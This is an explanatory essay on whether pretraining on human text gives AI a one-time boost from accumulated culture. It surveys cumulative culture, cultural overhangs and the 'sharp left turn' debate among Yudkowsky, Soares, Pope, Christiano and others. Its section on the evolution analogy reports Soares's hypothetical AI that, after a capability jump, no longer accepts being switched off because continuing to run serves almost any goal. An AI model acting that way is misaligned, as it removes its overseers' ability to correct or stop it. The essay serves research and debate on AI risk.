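# Pretraining on human data as a one-time harvest of humanity's accumulated culture

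## What cumulative culture, pretraining and the sharp left turn are

Humans became far more capable than other apes in a short time by evolutionary standards. According to *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011), within about 60,000 years they came to occupy a wider range than any other land animal. One explanation is that they had begun to pass on what they learned, so each generation could start where the last one stopped. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge from text that people wrote. The one-time argument, made by some writers, is that a species can start passing on what it learns only once, and language models already have the benefit because they train on the results, so AI has no comparable jump ahead.

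It is aimed at an older forecast, the sharp left turn, in which an AI's abilities at some point suddenly extend to many fields while its alignment, meaning its tendency to pursue what its developers intend, does not keep up. The forecast relies heavily on a comparison with human evolution. Whether the comparison holds depends on what set humans apart and how much of that an AI can acquire by reading.

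### Cumulative culture

Many animals learn from one another. Meerkat pups, for example, learned from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food that experimenters had introduced, but no later meerkat improved on the habit. In *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, Mesoudi and Thornton (2018) classify this as culture but not cumulative culture, which must meet four conditions: an individual or group changes its behaviour, others learn the change, the change improves performance, and these steps repeat to produce further improvements. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared the process to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns only one way.

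Humans are not the only animals that meet these conditions. In one experiment, homing pigeons flew a route in pairs, and the experimenters repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a novice. After five such "generations", the birds flew shorter routes than birds that had flown alone or with a fixed partner. But a route between two points can only get so short. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson add a stronger condition, that culture comes to include behaviour that "no single human individual could invent on their own". The argument about AI needs this stronger condition, because pigeons meet the weaker ones and have gained little from it.

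Manioc, also called cassava, is a good case. More than 500 million people rely on the root as a staple or an emergency food, and it contains compounds that release hydrogen cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon eat bitter varieties, which can contain a great deal of it. They scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the fibre, the starch and the liquid. They boil the liquid into a drink, but leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them. The women spend about a quarter of their day on this, according to the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in a passage that appears in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*

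One clever person probably could not have worked out the full process for making cassava safe. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents the vomiting and diarrhoea of acute poisoning, so a cook who stopped there would have good reason to think the food safe. The remaining cyanide causes goitre, nerve damage or paralysis of the legs over years, and by then few people would suspect a food they had eaten all their lives. In 1981 Hans Rosling, a young Swedish doctor in Mozambique, saw more and more patients whose legs had stopped working and could not find their symptoms in any textbook. The BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* links the condition, konzo, to cassava that has not gone through the full process.

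In *The evolutionary accessibility of cultural fitness landscapes*, Fogarty and Hoyle (2026) give rough figures for a simpler method with four steps. In their illustration, peeling removes half of the cyanide, soaking for a day removes 31 per cent of what is left, and boiling for 25 minutes removes 45 per cent of what is left after that. Grating removes none by itself, but it breaks open the root's cells, and they assume that this raises the share removed by soaking to 41 per cent. Boiling alone leaves 55 per cent of the cyanide, while all four steps together leave about 16 per cent.

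A community that changes its method one step at a time and keeps only the changes that help will have no reason to keep grating unless it already soaks its roots. It could add the four steps in 24 orders, and on these numbers 12 of them include a change that brings no gain, because grating comes before soaking.

Hugo Mercier, in Cognition and Culture's *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, objects that the early steps, up to and including boiling, are easy to explain because their effects are obvious to the people who carry them out. That seems right, and it narrows the claim to the steps whose benefits show only after years, which an individual could hardly discover.

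Tukanoan cooks needed no chemistry or books to process manioc this way. Their method belongs to the cultural stock, which is everything humans have learned and passed on, whether or not they wrote it down. The written record is the part of the stock that exists as text. It now includes manioc processing, because researchers measured the cyanide at each stage and published their results.

### Pretraining

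Language models draw on the cultural stock mainly through the written record, and they do so in pretraining, the first and largest stage of their training. A model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, which start out random. The training program feeds it a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The program then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual continuation more probable, and repeats this over trillions of words. Information about cyanide and soaking makes a text about manioc easier to predict, so such information ends up in the numbers as a by-product, without anyone entering it. Later stages of training turn the predictor into an assistant and give it practice at solving problems.

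*Limits to Learning*, an online essay, likens pretraining to imitation, in which a learner copies what others have already figured out. The essay compares imitation to third gear and trial and error to second, and says a learner who has caught up with everyone else has to drop back into second. People do this too, and human knowledge has kept growing. A large part of the dispute is about how well an AI would learn by trial and error.

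### Overhang

An overhang is a resource that has built up unused, so that whoever gains access to it can improve suddenly. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, imagines a company that designs better and better products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, even though the products had been improving gradually.

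Writers on AI applied the idea to human knowledge years before ChatGPT appeared. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, raises the possibility of a smart AI quickly reading the whole internet and becoming much better as a result. The knowledge it would gain is a cultural overhang, meaning knowledge that exists but that models have not yet absorbed or used.

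It is unclear what such an overhang implies. *Is there a culture overhang*, a question on the forum LessWrong, observes that culture has adapted to be easy for humans to learn. If AI learns in a similar way, it should quickly reach the frontier of human knowledge and then slow down. One reply reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Its example is GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, which could take in a book on cognitive biases without then looking for biases in itself. The reply suggests that at some threshold of learning ability, a system would begin to tell good ideas from bad ones, and could then exploit the whole stock of human culture at once.

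So the same overhang can lead to a slowdown or a jump, depending on whether models learn to use knowledge as they absorb it or store it first and learn to use it later. The amount of text is little help in predicting which will happen. In a thought experiment from the discussion, the world of 1500 had recorded everything people did for millennia. An AI could have trained on enormous amounts of data there, but that data would have contained far less culture than exists today.

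### The analogy with human evolution

The best-known statements of the evolutionary analogy date from 2022 and come from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that natural selection optimised our ancestors only for inclusive reproductive fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an animal leaves behind through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Humans eventually became able to land on the Moon, but their goals diverged from fitness. In Yudkowsky's account, this divergence came late in humanity's 50,000-year rise. Farming, which began about 40,000 years in, did not yet cause it. The divergence came when contraception and much other technology arrived in one burst, too fast for selection to respond.

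Yudkowsky argues that abilities carry over to new circumstances, while goals do not, because "reality hits back" at false beliefs. Someone who is wrong about the world makes bad predictions and suffers for them, whatever the subject, so many different pressures push a mind towards the same few ways of working things out. Goals get no similar correction. A taste for sweet food helped people reproduce where sugar was scarce, and nothing in that environment could have exposed the difference between wanting sugar and wanting descendants.

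Soares tells the same story with apes in *A central AI alignment problem*. Apes eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good, and they cannot reason about fitness. Humans can reason about fitness, but they still don't eat or mate for its sake, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

Soares therefore predicts that some team will build an AI that generalises far enough beyond its training to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and so to threaten the whole world more or less by itself. It would probably not need training in its most impressive feats, just as humans did not need generations of selection among rocket engineers to reach the Moon. At the same time, its alignment would turn out to be shallow. Soares imagines a company that has trained a system to let its operators switch it off and not to assume that bad outcomes are unlikely.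 After the turn, the system still avoids that assumption, because accurate beliefs are useful everywhere, but it no longer accepts being switched off, because a system with almost any goal does better if it keeps running.

None of this requires an AI that rewrites its own code. Soares notes that humans surpassed the other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

Soares says he is summarising his position, not arguing for it. One reply he reports hearing is that perhaps the human advantage was simply the invention of culture, and nothing that arises within an existing culture can gain the same advantage over it. He leaves this unanswered. But the analogy rests on one case, as Yudkowsky grants when he calls it "our one data point", and a single case cannot show which of its features produced the advantage. Human ancestors acquired unusual brains and also began to accumulate culture,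 and the Moon landing needed both.

### Speed, jump and loss of alignment

People discussing the sharp left turn often conflate three claims: that AI will improve quickly, that it will improve in a jump, and that alignment will fail during the jump. AI could improve quickly without a jump, and alignment could hold even if there were one.

World output now doubles about every 25 years. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky's opponent in the debate that Alexander recounts, expects it to double within four years at some point, and to do so before it ever doubles within one year. A four-year doubling would be about six times as fast as today's growth and would upend most people's lives. It would still be gradual in the sense that matters here, because people would have warning of each stage from the one before.

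A jump is a break in the trend, and whether there is one can depend on what one measures. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 produces a paper in a third-tier journal, while going from 66 to 200 changes all of society. The rate of progress is the same in both years, though it would not feel the same. The forecast is for a change on the scale of the gap between humans and other apes, so evidence of a steep curve does not by itself confirm it.

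Soares expects an AI to lose its alignment at the same time as its abilities jump, but alignment could also decay gradually while abilities grow steadily, or survive a jump intact. In his review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes presents the argument that alignment could survive, which he attributes to Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope. The argument is that knowing what people want is usually easier than knowing how to achieve it. Someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still firmly oppose making one, and an AI that had learned such preferences could apply them to things nobody yet knows how to do.

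The argument about culture bears on the jump. Someone who accepts it can without contradiction expect very fast progress and fear that alignment will fail.

### Four positions and what divides them

Pope is also the best-known advocate of the one-time argument. He argued in 2023 that humans pulled ahead of other animals because they pass on far more ideas, and that language models already share this advantage. The one-time argument rules out a jump like the one humans made, but it allows for steady progress well past what humans know. The LessWrong question contains a more pessimistic view of AI progress, in which models level off near the limit of human knowledge because they have little left to copy.

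Defenders of the sharp left turn reply that science needs people to pick out the sound ideas and build on them, as well as to receive them. Byrnes thinks that an AI able to do all of this by itself could go "arbitrarily far beyond existing human knowledge". He would bet on a transition more gradual than a single training run, though it might last only a couple of years. Yudkowsky's example is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself.

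The fourth position accepts that culture caused the human jump and takes this as a reason to expect another. Models have inherited the knowledge that humans accumulated, and they could begin to accumulate their own, with each generation of AI learning what earlier ones had discovered. That would repeat the start of human cumulative culture with much faster learners.

Evidence could make each of these views more or less plausible. If better brains and not culture caused the human jump, the one-time argument loses its main premise. Whether any cultural overhang is left depends partly on how much of the written record models have already used and how much know-how was never written down. The levelling-off view is weaker wherever AI discovers things that no human knew, as it has in Go. But Go has a verifier, an outside check that reliably shows whether an answer is right, because the rules settle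 who has won. Moral philosophy and military strategy have none, so an AI would need discernment there, the ability to judge whether an idea is sound without such a check. For AI to build its own stock of knowledge, discoveries must also pass from one model to the next. Even then, the new knowledge might arrive as steadily as human science has, with no jump.

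## The case that AI absorbs human culture only once

The argument that AI absorbs human culture only once grew out of attempts to explain the sudden rise of humans without predicting that AI would rise the same way. Paul Christiano made an early attempt in 2018, based on what natural selection had favoured. Later writers focused on culture.

### Selection that passed culture by

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that natural selection was not mainly favouring chimpanzees that were good at technology, science or accumulating culture. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees far better at all three, but selection did little to spread such changes. It acts on individuals, and an individual barely benefits from teaching the next generation, even though a group gains a great deal when its members share knowledge. Once individuals benefited more from these abilities, selection could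 improve them very fast.

AI developers, by contrast, try to make useful systems all along. If a simple change would make AI much more useful, someone will probably find a weaker version of it first and sell that. Christiano therefore expects AI's usefulness to rise fairly steadily.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo named this the changing selection pressures argument and examined it in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He gave a 50 per cent chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only a 30 per cent chance that people will keep pursuing every simple and powerful change to their AIs. One reader pointed out that if Christiano needs both, the argument has about a 15 per cent chance of being right. Ngo replied that he had still moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because after several rounds of rebuttal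 he was no longer confident that the debate was about the right thing.

One of Ngo's doubts is that culture may have been nearly useless to chimpanzees, in which case selecting for it would have brought them little benefit. He cites experiments by Lewis and Laland on how accurately learners copy. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the first mistake comes, on average, in round 1/(1 − *p*) of copying. That is round 10 at 90 per cent accuracy, round 20 at 95 per cent and round 100 at 99 per cent. A species whose memory and attention improved gradually could therefore reach a point where culture suddenly became useful. A breeder selecting for culture from the start would have met the same sudden change, and an AI developer might too.

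Ngo assigned a 40 per cent probability to this kind of explanation, 45 per cent to Christiano's and 15 per cent to culture being too complex for other animals to acquire. He also suggested imagining monkeys bred over many generations for their progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano would expect them to advance much more smoothly than humans did, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting them to advance about as abruptly.

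His other doubt is about developers. A whole field can neglect a powerful idea, as researchers did with neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of early versions. Developers also let the training program determine a network's inner workings. When they can't measure the ability they want, they have to train for something easier and hope that ability comes with it, as happened with GPT-3.

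A commenter on Ngo's post argues that what developers aim for matters more than their skill, so even clumsy developers should see usefulness rise steadily if they keep judging their systems by it. This is persuasive for abilities that help a little as soon as they appear, but less persuasive for an ability that provides no benefit until several others are in place. Lewis and Laland's result suggests that culture is an ability of this second kind.

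### A step from zero to one

Christiano's argument does not rule out a second jump, since selection could shift again. The case for a one-time jump also rests on the claim that starting to accumulate knowledge is a bigger change than any later improvement in accumulating it. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, makes this point about scientific concepts and credits the economist Robin Hanson with essentially the same idea. Biologists went from no understanding of natural selection to an elaborate theory of life, which they can refine but whose basics they cannot discover again.

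A LessWrong commenter applied the idea to culture, drawing on Joseph Henrich's account of human evolution, and called cultural accumulation a "zero-to-one discontinuity". The commenter argued that a species can go for ages without accumulating any culture, but its power explodes soon after it begins to accumulate a little. Accumulating slightly faster after that does not produce another explosion. Early humans built a culture separate from other animals, whereas an AI slightly better than people at accumulating knowledge would join an existing civilisation and contribute to it much as a brilliant professor does, or a worker whom employers could copy.

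Much depends on the word "slightly". People already build on each other's discoveries, but an AI that did so a thousand times faster might not remain one contributor among many.

Jacob Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) gives another reason to think the step cannot recur. Cannell describes human brains as ordinary primate brains, somewhat larger and trained for longer, which language then made programmable. A general-purpose computer can run any program, and a better computer runs the same programs faster without becoming more general. Cannell thinks the same is true of minds that can learn from language, so there is no higher level of generality for AI to reach. He still expects enormous change, because AIs can run faster than people and go on learning indefinitely, but he doubts that an AI will go from the ability of one person to that of a civilisation within days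 or hours.

### The argument in its strongest form

None of these versions explains in detail why the human jump was so large. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, proposes an explanation based on how much learning animals lose when they die. The essay won one of two $50,000 first prizes in a 135-entry contest run by the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, notes that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays. The researcher Jan Kulveit, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Byrnes have disputed parts of Pope's essay.

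Combined with the earlier versions, the argument runs as follows:

1. Most of the gap between what humans and other apes can do comes from accumulated knowledge, not from the intelligence of individuals.
2. Before our ancestors began to accumulate knowledge, almost everything an animal learned died with it, so every generation wasted an enormous amount of learning.
3. A species can go from losing nearly all of that learning to building on it only once, and later improvements bring smaller gains.
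4. AI training already builds on what it has learned, because each adjustment to a model starts from the last one, and pretraining also gives every new model the written record.
5. AI development has no other waste of comparable size that someone could suddenly put an end to.
6. Therefore AI has no jump ahead of it comparable to the human one.

Pope himself concludes only that human evolution is no evidence about AI if we know what caused the human jump and AI development lacks that cause. He imagines a carmaker whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. This gives other carmakers no reason to expect explosions, though their cars might still catch fire for other reasons. Showing that AI will make no such jump would also require examining AI development directly and finding nothing else in it that could cause one.

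### How much faster culture runs than genes

Pope compares learning within a lifetime with natural selection. He assumes that a brain makes two small changes, or updates, per second in response to experience and that a generation lasts 20 years. That gives roughly 1.2 billion updates per generation. Natural selection makes one update in that time, when some animals leave more offspring than others and the mix of genes shifts.

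People never pass on most of what they learn. Pope supposes that 1 part in 10,000 becomes a lasting part of culture. Dividing 1.2 billion by 10,000 gives 120,000, so culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

The most important assumption here is that one brain update and one generation of selection are comparable units. A single brain update might record that a cup is hot, while a generation of selection reflects the births and deaths of a whole population. Pope thinks the comparison if anything favors evolution, because the brain probably learns more from each update. But if one generation of selection equaled 1,000 brain updates, culture would be only about 120 times as fast, and if it equaled 100,000, the two would run at nearly the same speed. The figures of two updates a second and 1 part in 10,000 are also assumptions.

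The qualitative claim doesn't depend on these numbers. As Pope notes, the human brain's design changed very little while culture transformed what people could do, so by then culture must have been changing much faster than the brain.

The estimate cannot show that humans have already taken most of the gain from sharing what they learn. If people pass on 1 part in 10,000 of what they learn, they lose the other 9,999, and learners that could share everything might seem to have another 10,000-fold gain ahead of them. Much of the lost learning is surely repetition, since every child learns to walk, and much of the rest would help nobody else, but nobody knows how much of it would be useful.

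Other animals also pass on some of what they learn, as the meerkats with their boiled eggs did, so genes are not quite the only way information passes between generations. Pope's argument still holds if the amount animals pass on this way stays roughly constant. Each generation then gets the same head start beyond what its genes provide, whereas in human culture the amount passed on keeps growing.

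A reader of the essay raises a harder objection, that humans made at least two jumps. One came when people began to behave in recognisably modern ways, and another when enough of them were living together. Pope's mechanism explains the first. Even if the second was the same process speeding up as more people contributed to it, a species that already had culture would still have sped up dramatically when its learners became more numerous and better connected. AI developers can add learners far faster than farming villages could.

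### Why training wastes less

Pope describes evolution as two nested learning processes. An animal starts almost from scratch, takes billions of learning steps and dies before selection takes a single step. The equivalent in AI would be to run a learner for billions of steps, delete it, make one small change to the design and start again, which no sensible developer would do.

Researchers have tried milder versions. One method, model-agnostic meta-learning, spent 10 to 40 times as much computation on its inner learning process as on its outer one. Later researchers removed nearly all of the inner process and got about the same performance. Developers usually choose the design and settings with the help of small models, then put most of the effort into one large model. OpenAI reported that it could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1/1,000 to 1/10,000 as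 much computation.

One objection is that developers usually train each new model from scratch, so the old model's learning seems to be lost, as an ape's is when it dies. Pope replies that each leading model uses so much more compute than the one before that recovering the old learning would add little.

Suppose each model uses 10 times the compute of the last, and the newest uses 1,000 units. Its predecessors used 100, 10, 1 and so on, or about 111 units in total. Even if developers could reuse all of that perfectly, it would add only about 11 per cent to the newest model's compute. In general, if compute grows by a factor of *g* each time, all earlier models together used 1/(*g* − 1) times as much compute as the newest one.

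| Growth from one model to the next | What all earlier models together would add |
|---|---|
| 100 times | 1 per cent |
| 10 times | 11 per cent |
| 3 times | 50 per cent |
| 2 times | 100 per cent |

Growth has not always been that fast. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI's earlier GPT releases were each roughly 100 times larger than the last, and that GPT-5 broke the pattern in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's because OpenAI was concentrating on the stages after pretraining. If GPT-5 could have reused all of GPT-4.5's training, the compute behind it would therefore have more than doubled.

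So Pope's premise that each leading model uses far more compute than the last has at least one exception. His conclusion still holds, because a doubling is far smaller than a factor of 100,000. Even if compute stopped growing, developers would need about 100,000 equally large training runs to build up an overhang of that size.

Pope also doubted that OpenAI used as much compute to tune GPT-4's design as it did for the final training run. But Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to training its released models or running them for users. That doesn't refute a guess about GPT-4, but labs clearly do more than tune a few small models and then train a big one. Still, the learning in these experiments isn't lost in the way an ape's was. Labs may discard the experimental models,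 but researchers use the results to design the next model. And if experiments took ten times as much compute as final runs, recovering all of it would give a total of about 11 times the compute of the final runs alone.

The comparison with apes fits better after training ends. According to a discussion under Cannell's essay, GPT-style models can gain new long-term knowledge only through large training runs. What a model works out while doing a task for a user is therefore lost unless someone saves it or trains a model on it. Pope's argument about compute covers training runs and omits this loss. With millions of copies at work, the loss could be large, though much of it would again be repetition.

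### A stock of text that stays nearly the same

A year before Pope, *Takeoff speeds, the chimps analogy, and the Cultural Intelligence Hypothesis* (2022) reached a similar conclusion from a different argument. The cultural intelligence hypothesis holds that humans are smarter than chimpanzees largely because they are better at learning from one another, especially through language. The post cites children who grew up without human company and showed no remarkable thinking ability. It also cites tests in which apes did about as well as human infants except at social learning.

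On this account, chimpanzees were stuck because they had neither the skill to learn much from others nor much to learn from them. Being good at absorbing culture gave little advantage when there was little to absorb, and culture could not accumulate until animals were good at absorbing it. Once human ancestors escaped this trap, each improvement in skill enlarged the culture, and the larger culture made further skill more valuable.

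Language models were never in the trap, because their developers could give them an enormous amount of text from the start. A model that uses the text better makes better predictions, so training has always rewarded learning from it well. The text also stays nearly the same from one model to the next until AIs add a significant amount of knowledge. The post therefore predicts that models will get better at using a nearly fixed stock, without the feedback that drove the progress of human ancestors.

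This argument resembles Pope's, but the two rely on different overhangs. Pope's is the learning that animals had done and then lost. Nobody had recorded it, so no ape could have recovered it by reading. The post's is the culture stored in the written record. If models turned out to have read only a tenth of the world's useful text, Pope's account of evolution would be unaffected, but the post's argument would need an explanation of why the other nine tenths could not set off a jump. If developers found a way for millions of working models to pool what they learn, that would be a problem for Pope's argument, because a large amount of lost learning would become usable all at once. The post already makes an exception for the time when AIs contribute substantially to knowledge.

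A fixed stock also doesn't guarantee steady progress, because models might learn to use what they have stored only past some threshold. The post acknowledges this possibility but considers it unlikely, because language models had improved steadily. That is reasonable evidence about the models of the time, but it would not reveal a threshold that no model had yet reached. One reader added that text is only one source of data, and that another source might do for AI what farming did for people.

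### The routes to fast takeoff that Pope leaves open

Pope describes two ways AI progress could still become very fast. AIs could contribute to AI research, with progress accelerating sharply at around the point where they contribute more than people do. They could also seek out training data that gives them new abilities. For example, an AI trying to improve at bioengineering might repeatedly collect and analyse biological data, much faster than human scientists do.

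Pope expects either route to be less abrupt than the human jump, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. Developers could also study both routes in advance, since some existing AI systems already do a little of each. And he expects the gains to be less general. Humans became good at so many things by finding ways to learn from one field after another, partly through science. On this view, an AI that gathered biological data would get better at biology, but there would be no reason to expect it to improve suddenly at everything else.

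He is fairly optimistic about alignment too. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven advances in capability, from better use of training data to new network designs, and expects no advance to interfere catastrophically with any technique. He says anyone could test this by picking one from each list at random and checking whether the technique still works. Such tests would be useful, but they would cover advances made at a human pace. If AIs did most of the research, a lab might have to run the same checks on many more changes in much less time.

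Pope thinks the data route is the riskier of the two, because a model's values and goals come largely from its training data, much more than from details of its design. An AI that keeps rewriting its own data could drift away from what people want, and the effects are hard to predict when later models train on the output of earlier ones. He concedes that this loop resembles human cultural development more closely than AI research does. But he sees no store of lost learning for it to recover, and he expects it to slow without new experiments, as scientific theory does.

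## The view that models level off near the limit of human knowledge

The view that progress will slow once models have absorbed human knowledge is a stronger claim than the one-time argument. One can accept the one-time argument and reject this view, because Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* against a sudden release of hidden resources, not against steady progress. It is harder to hold this view and reject the one-time argument, because someone who expects models to stall near the limit of human knowledge can hardly expect them to leap past it.

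The reasons for expecting a slowdown come from several sources, and some of the people who gave them don't expect AI as a whole to level off.

### Knowledge shaped for human learners

The LessWrong question about cultural overhang proposes the most direct mechanism for this leveling off. Culture lasts only if people can learn it, pass it on and combine it with other things they know. Over generations, teachers and writers drop what pupils can't follow and improve the rest, so the material becomes unusually easy for anything that learns roughly as people do. Mathematicians took generations to work out calculus, and teenagers now learn the basics in a year. A model trained on such material should quickly catch up with what people already know. To go further, it has to find ideas that nobody has simplified yet.

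The questioner also expects a few easy discoveries just beyond current human knowledge before progress slows. More tentatively, they suggest that people might find it surprisingly easy to keep up with AI if its new ideas also suit human minds.

This is a reason to expect a slowdown, but how much the slowdown would matter depends on the starting speed. Suppose a model absorbs 400 years of physics in a month and then becomes a thousand times slower because it has to make its own discoveries. It would still discover as much in the next 83 years as physicists did in 400. The mechanism also depends on models learning much as people do. If they don't, material suited to people gives them no special advantage, and there is less reason to expect them to slow down when it runs out.

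Commenters on the question object that individual people regularly get well beyond their culture, so a program better than people at finding the relevant parts of the written record should get further still. They also mention AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any method people had devised. But it learned from structures that laboratories had measured, so its success is evidence against a ceiling on AI in general, but much weaker evidence against a ceiling on what a model can get from culture alone.

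A second thought experiment supports the reply that expects a jump instead. In it, copies of a 12-year-old spend 1,000 years reading the whole internet and probably produce little of use to the world. Copies of a 19-year-old might produce a great deal, and the change between those ages could be abrupt, because at some point the copies become able to plan, divide up the work and notice when an approach is failing. The writer who proposed the experiment adds that such a reader might achieve less than this suggests, because people have already searched for powerful ideas for a long time and may have left fewer to find.

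### Running out of data and running out of culture

The thought experiment about the world of 1500 separates a cultural overhang from a data overhang, which consists of recordings that no model has trained on. The two can also run out at different times. A model might have read every chemistry paper without connecting a result in one to an unsolved problem in another, so its developers would have no new text to train it on but plenty of knowledge it hadn't used. Developers could also film every street in the world and gain an enormous amount of data that contains hardly any new culture.

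The best-known warning about data came in December 2024 from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist. He compared training data to fossil fuel, since the data took a long time to accumulate and can't be replaced when there is only one internet. According to Reuters' *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (2024), he concluded that improving AI by pretraining on ever more data was starting to reach its limits. He expected the next big change to come from systems that reason, which he thought would be much less predictable.

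The comparison is loose, because later models can train on the same text again. Developers still run short, because they can buy ten times as many chips but can't find ten times as much human writing. When the shortage starts to matter depends on how much unused text remains.

In November 2025, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that pretraining data is "very clearly finite" and that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, when companies could count on better results from more data and computing power. He said the field now has to look for new methods again, with much bigger computers. He did not conclude that AI would stop improving, and his company, SSI, is trying to build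 superintelligence.

His deeper worry is that models are far worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to something new. A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction as much data as a model and knows much less, but knows it more deeply. Sutskever compares models to a more extreme version of a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student, who practises for 100 hours and also does well, will probably have the better career.

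If he is right, models should be weakest just beyond the limit of human knowledge, where nobody has written the practice problems. That gives the levelling-off view some support regardless of how much text is left. It would also mean that the slowdown comes from current training methods and would end if someone found a better one.

### Imitation and innovation

The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks language models are cultural technologies like writing, print and libraries, which let people use what others have learned, and that it is a mistake to treat them as minds. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) bases this view on a distinction between imitation and innovation, both of which cultural progress needs. Imitation spreads existing knowledge and extends it a little. For example, someone who has reached a shelf with a short ladder can infer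 that a taller ladder will reach a higher shelf. Innovation produces new knowledge through contact with a changing world, and often requires an idea unlike anything the innovator has seen. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, whether or not it was true, so Gopnik and her colleagues see nothing in it designed to find things out.

They tested the difference with everyday objects. In one problem, people had to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. People associate the ruler with a compass, but the teapot has a round base to trace. Separately, the researchers asked which object went best with the compass. They asked five language models the same questions, with the options in every possible order.

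| | Picked the associated object when asked what goes together | Picked the useful object when asked to solve the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9 per cent | 95.7 per cent |
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4 per cent | 85.2 per cent |
| GPT-4 | 83.3 per cent | 75.9 per cent |
| GPT-3.5 | 73.1 per cent | 58.9 per cent |
| Claude | 69.9 per cent | 58.2 per cent |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8 per cent | 45.7 per cent |
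| text-davinci-003 | 59.9 per cent | 8.9 per cent |

Random guessing among three objects would score 33 per cent. The weakest model solved only 9 per cent of the problems, which suggests that relying on association led it to wrong answers, as the imitation account would predict. But GPT-4 came within ten points of the children. Since the language models' scores ranged from 9 to 76 per cent, this looks more like an ability that improves with better training than one that text predictors can't have. Yiu and colleagues caution that GPT-4 had also trained on images and on human ratings of its answers, so they couldn't tell what had helped. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones are far stronger.

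Their other experiments used a machine that lights up and plays music when someone puts the right block or combination of blocks on it. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by playing with the machine. Several language models, including ChatGPT, failed to infer it from written descriptions of the children's trials. The comparison isn't quite even, since the children chose their own trials and the models only read about them. But two programs that learned by acting also did badly, despite far more training than the children had, so acting on the world was evidently not enough by itself.

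### Libraries, markets and card catalogues

Gopnik later made the case with the political scientist Henry Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), which adds markets and bureaucracies to the list of comparisons. A price condenses many facts about who makes a product and who wants it, so buyers can act without knowing them. A language model condenses human writing in a similar way, and also loses detail. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing on letters by thousands of earlier applicants.

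On this view, more data and computing power will not turn current designs into intelligent agents. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why a future system could not investigate the world as people do, but they considered every existing attempt very far from doing so. They also expect language models to help with discovery by revealing connections between fields that no single person could see. This could be a large exception to the leveling off, because human discoveries often come from connecting other people's findings.

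Farrell puts the limit more sharply in the August 2025 essay *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* Farrell argues that models lack direct contact with physical reality, so they can't readily do the experimental learning that produces the most useful innovations, and their value will keep depending on human culture. This argument applies better to a model that only reads than to one that writes a program, runs it and learns from the crash. Some scholars who also regard language models as cultural technologies, such as Leif Weatherby, have less reason to expect this limit, because they draw no sharp line between passing culture on and discovering something.

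Shalizi explains that a model trained to predict text produces more text with the same patterns. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), he says that worrying about such a model becoming an uncontrollable intelligence makes about as much sense as having nightmares about card catalogues going feral. He borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to individuals and dies with them, and intellect, the part of intelligence that a society has stored. Inventing the alphabet took intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it can learn it. Shalizi thinks language models provide intellect but not intelligence.

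Shalizi restated this in March 2026 in *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2026). He argues that generative AI retrieves and combines information by formula, that much of human culture is also formulaic, and that formulas are traditions. He therefore calls generative AI "mechanized/prosthetic tradition". His earlier essay gives oral epics and the standard layout of scientific papers as examples of useful formulas.

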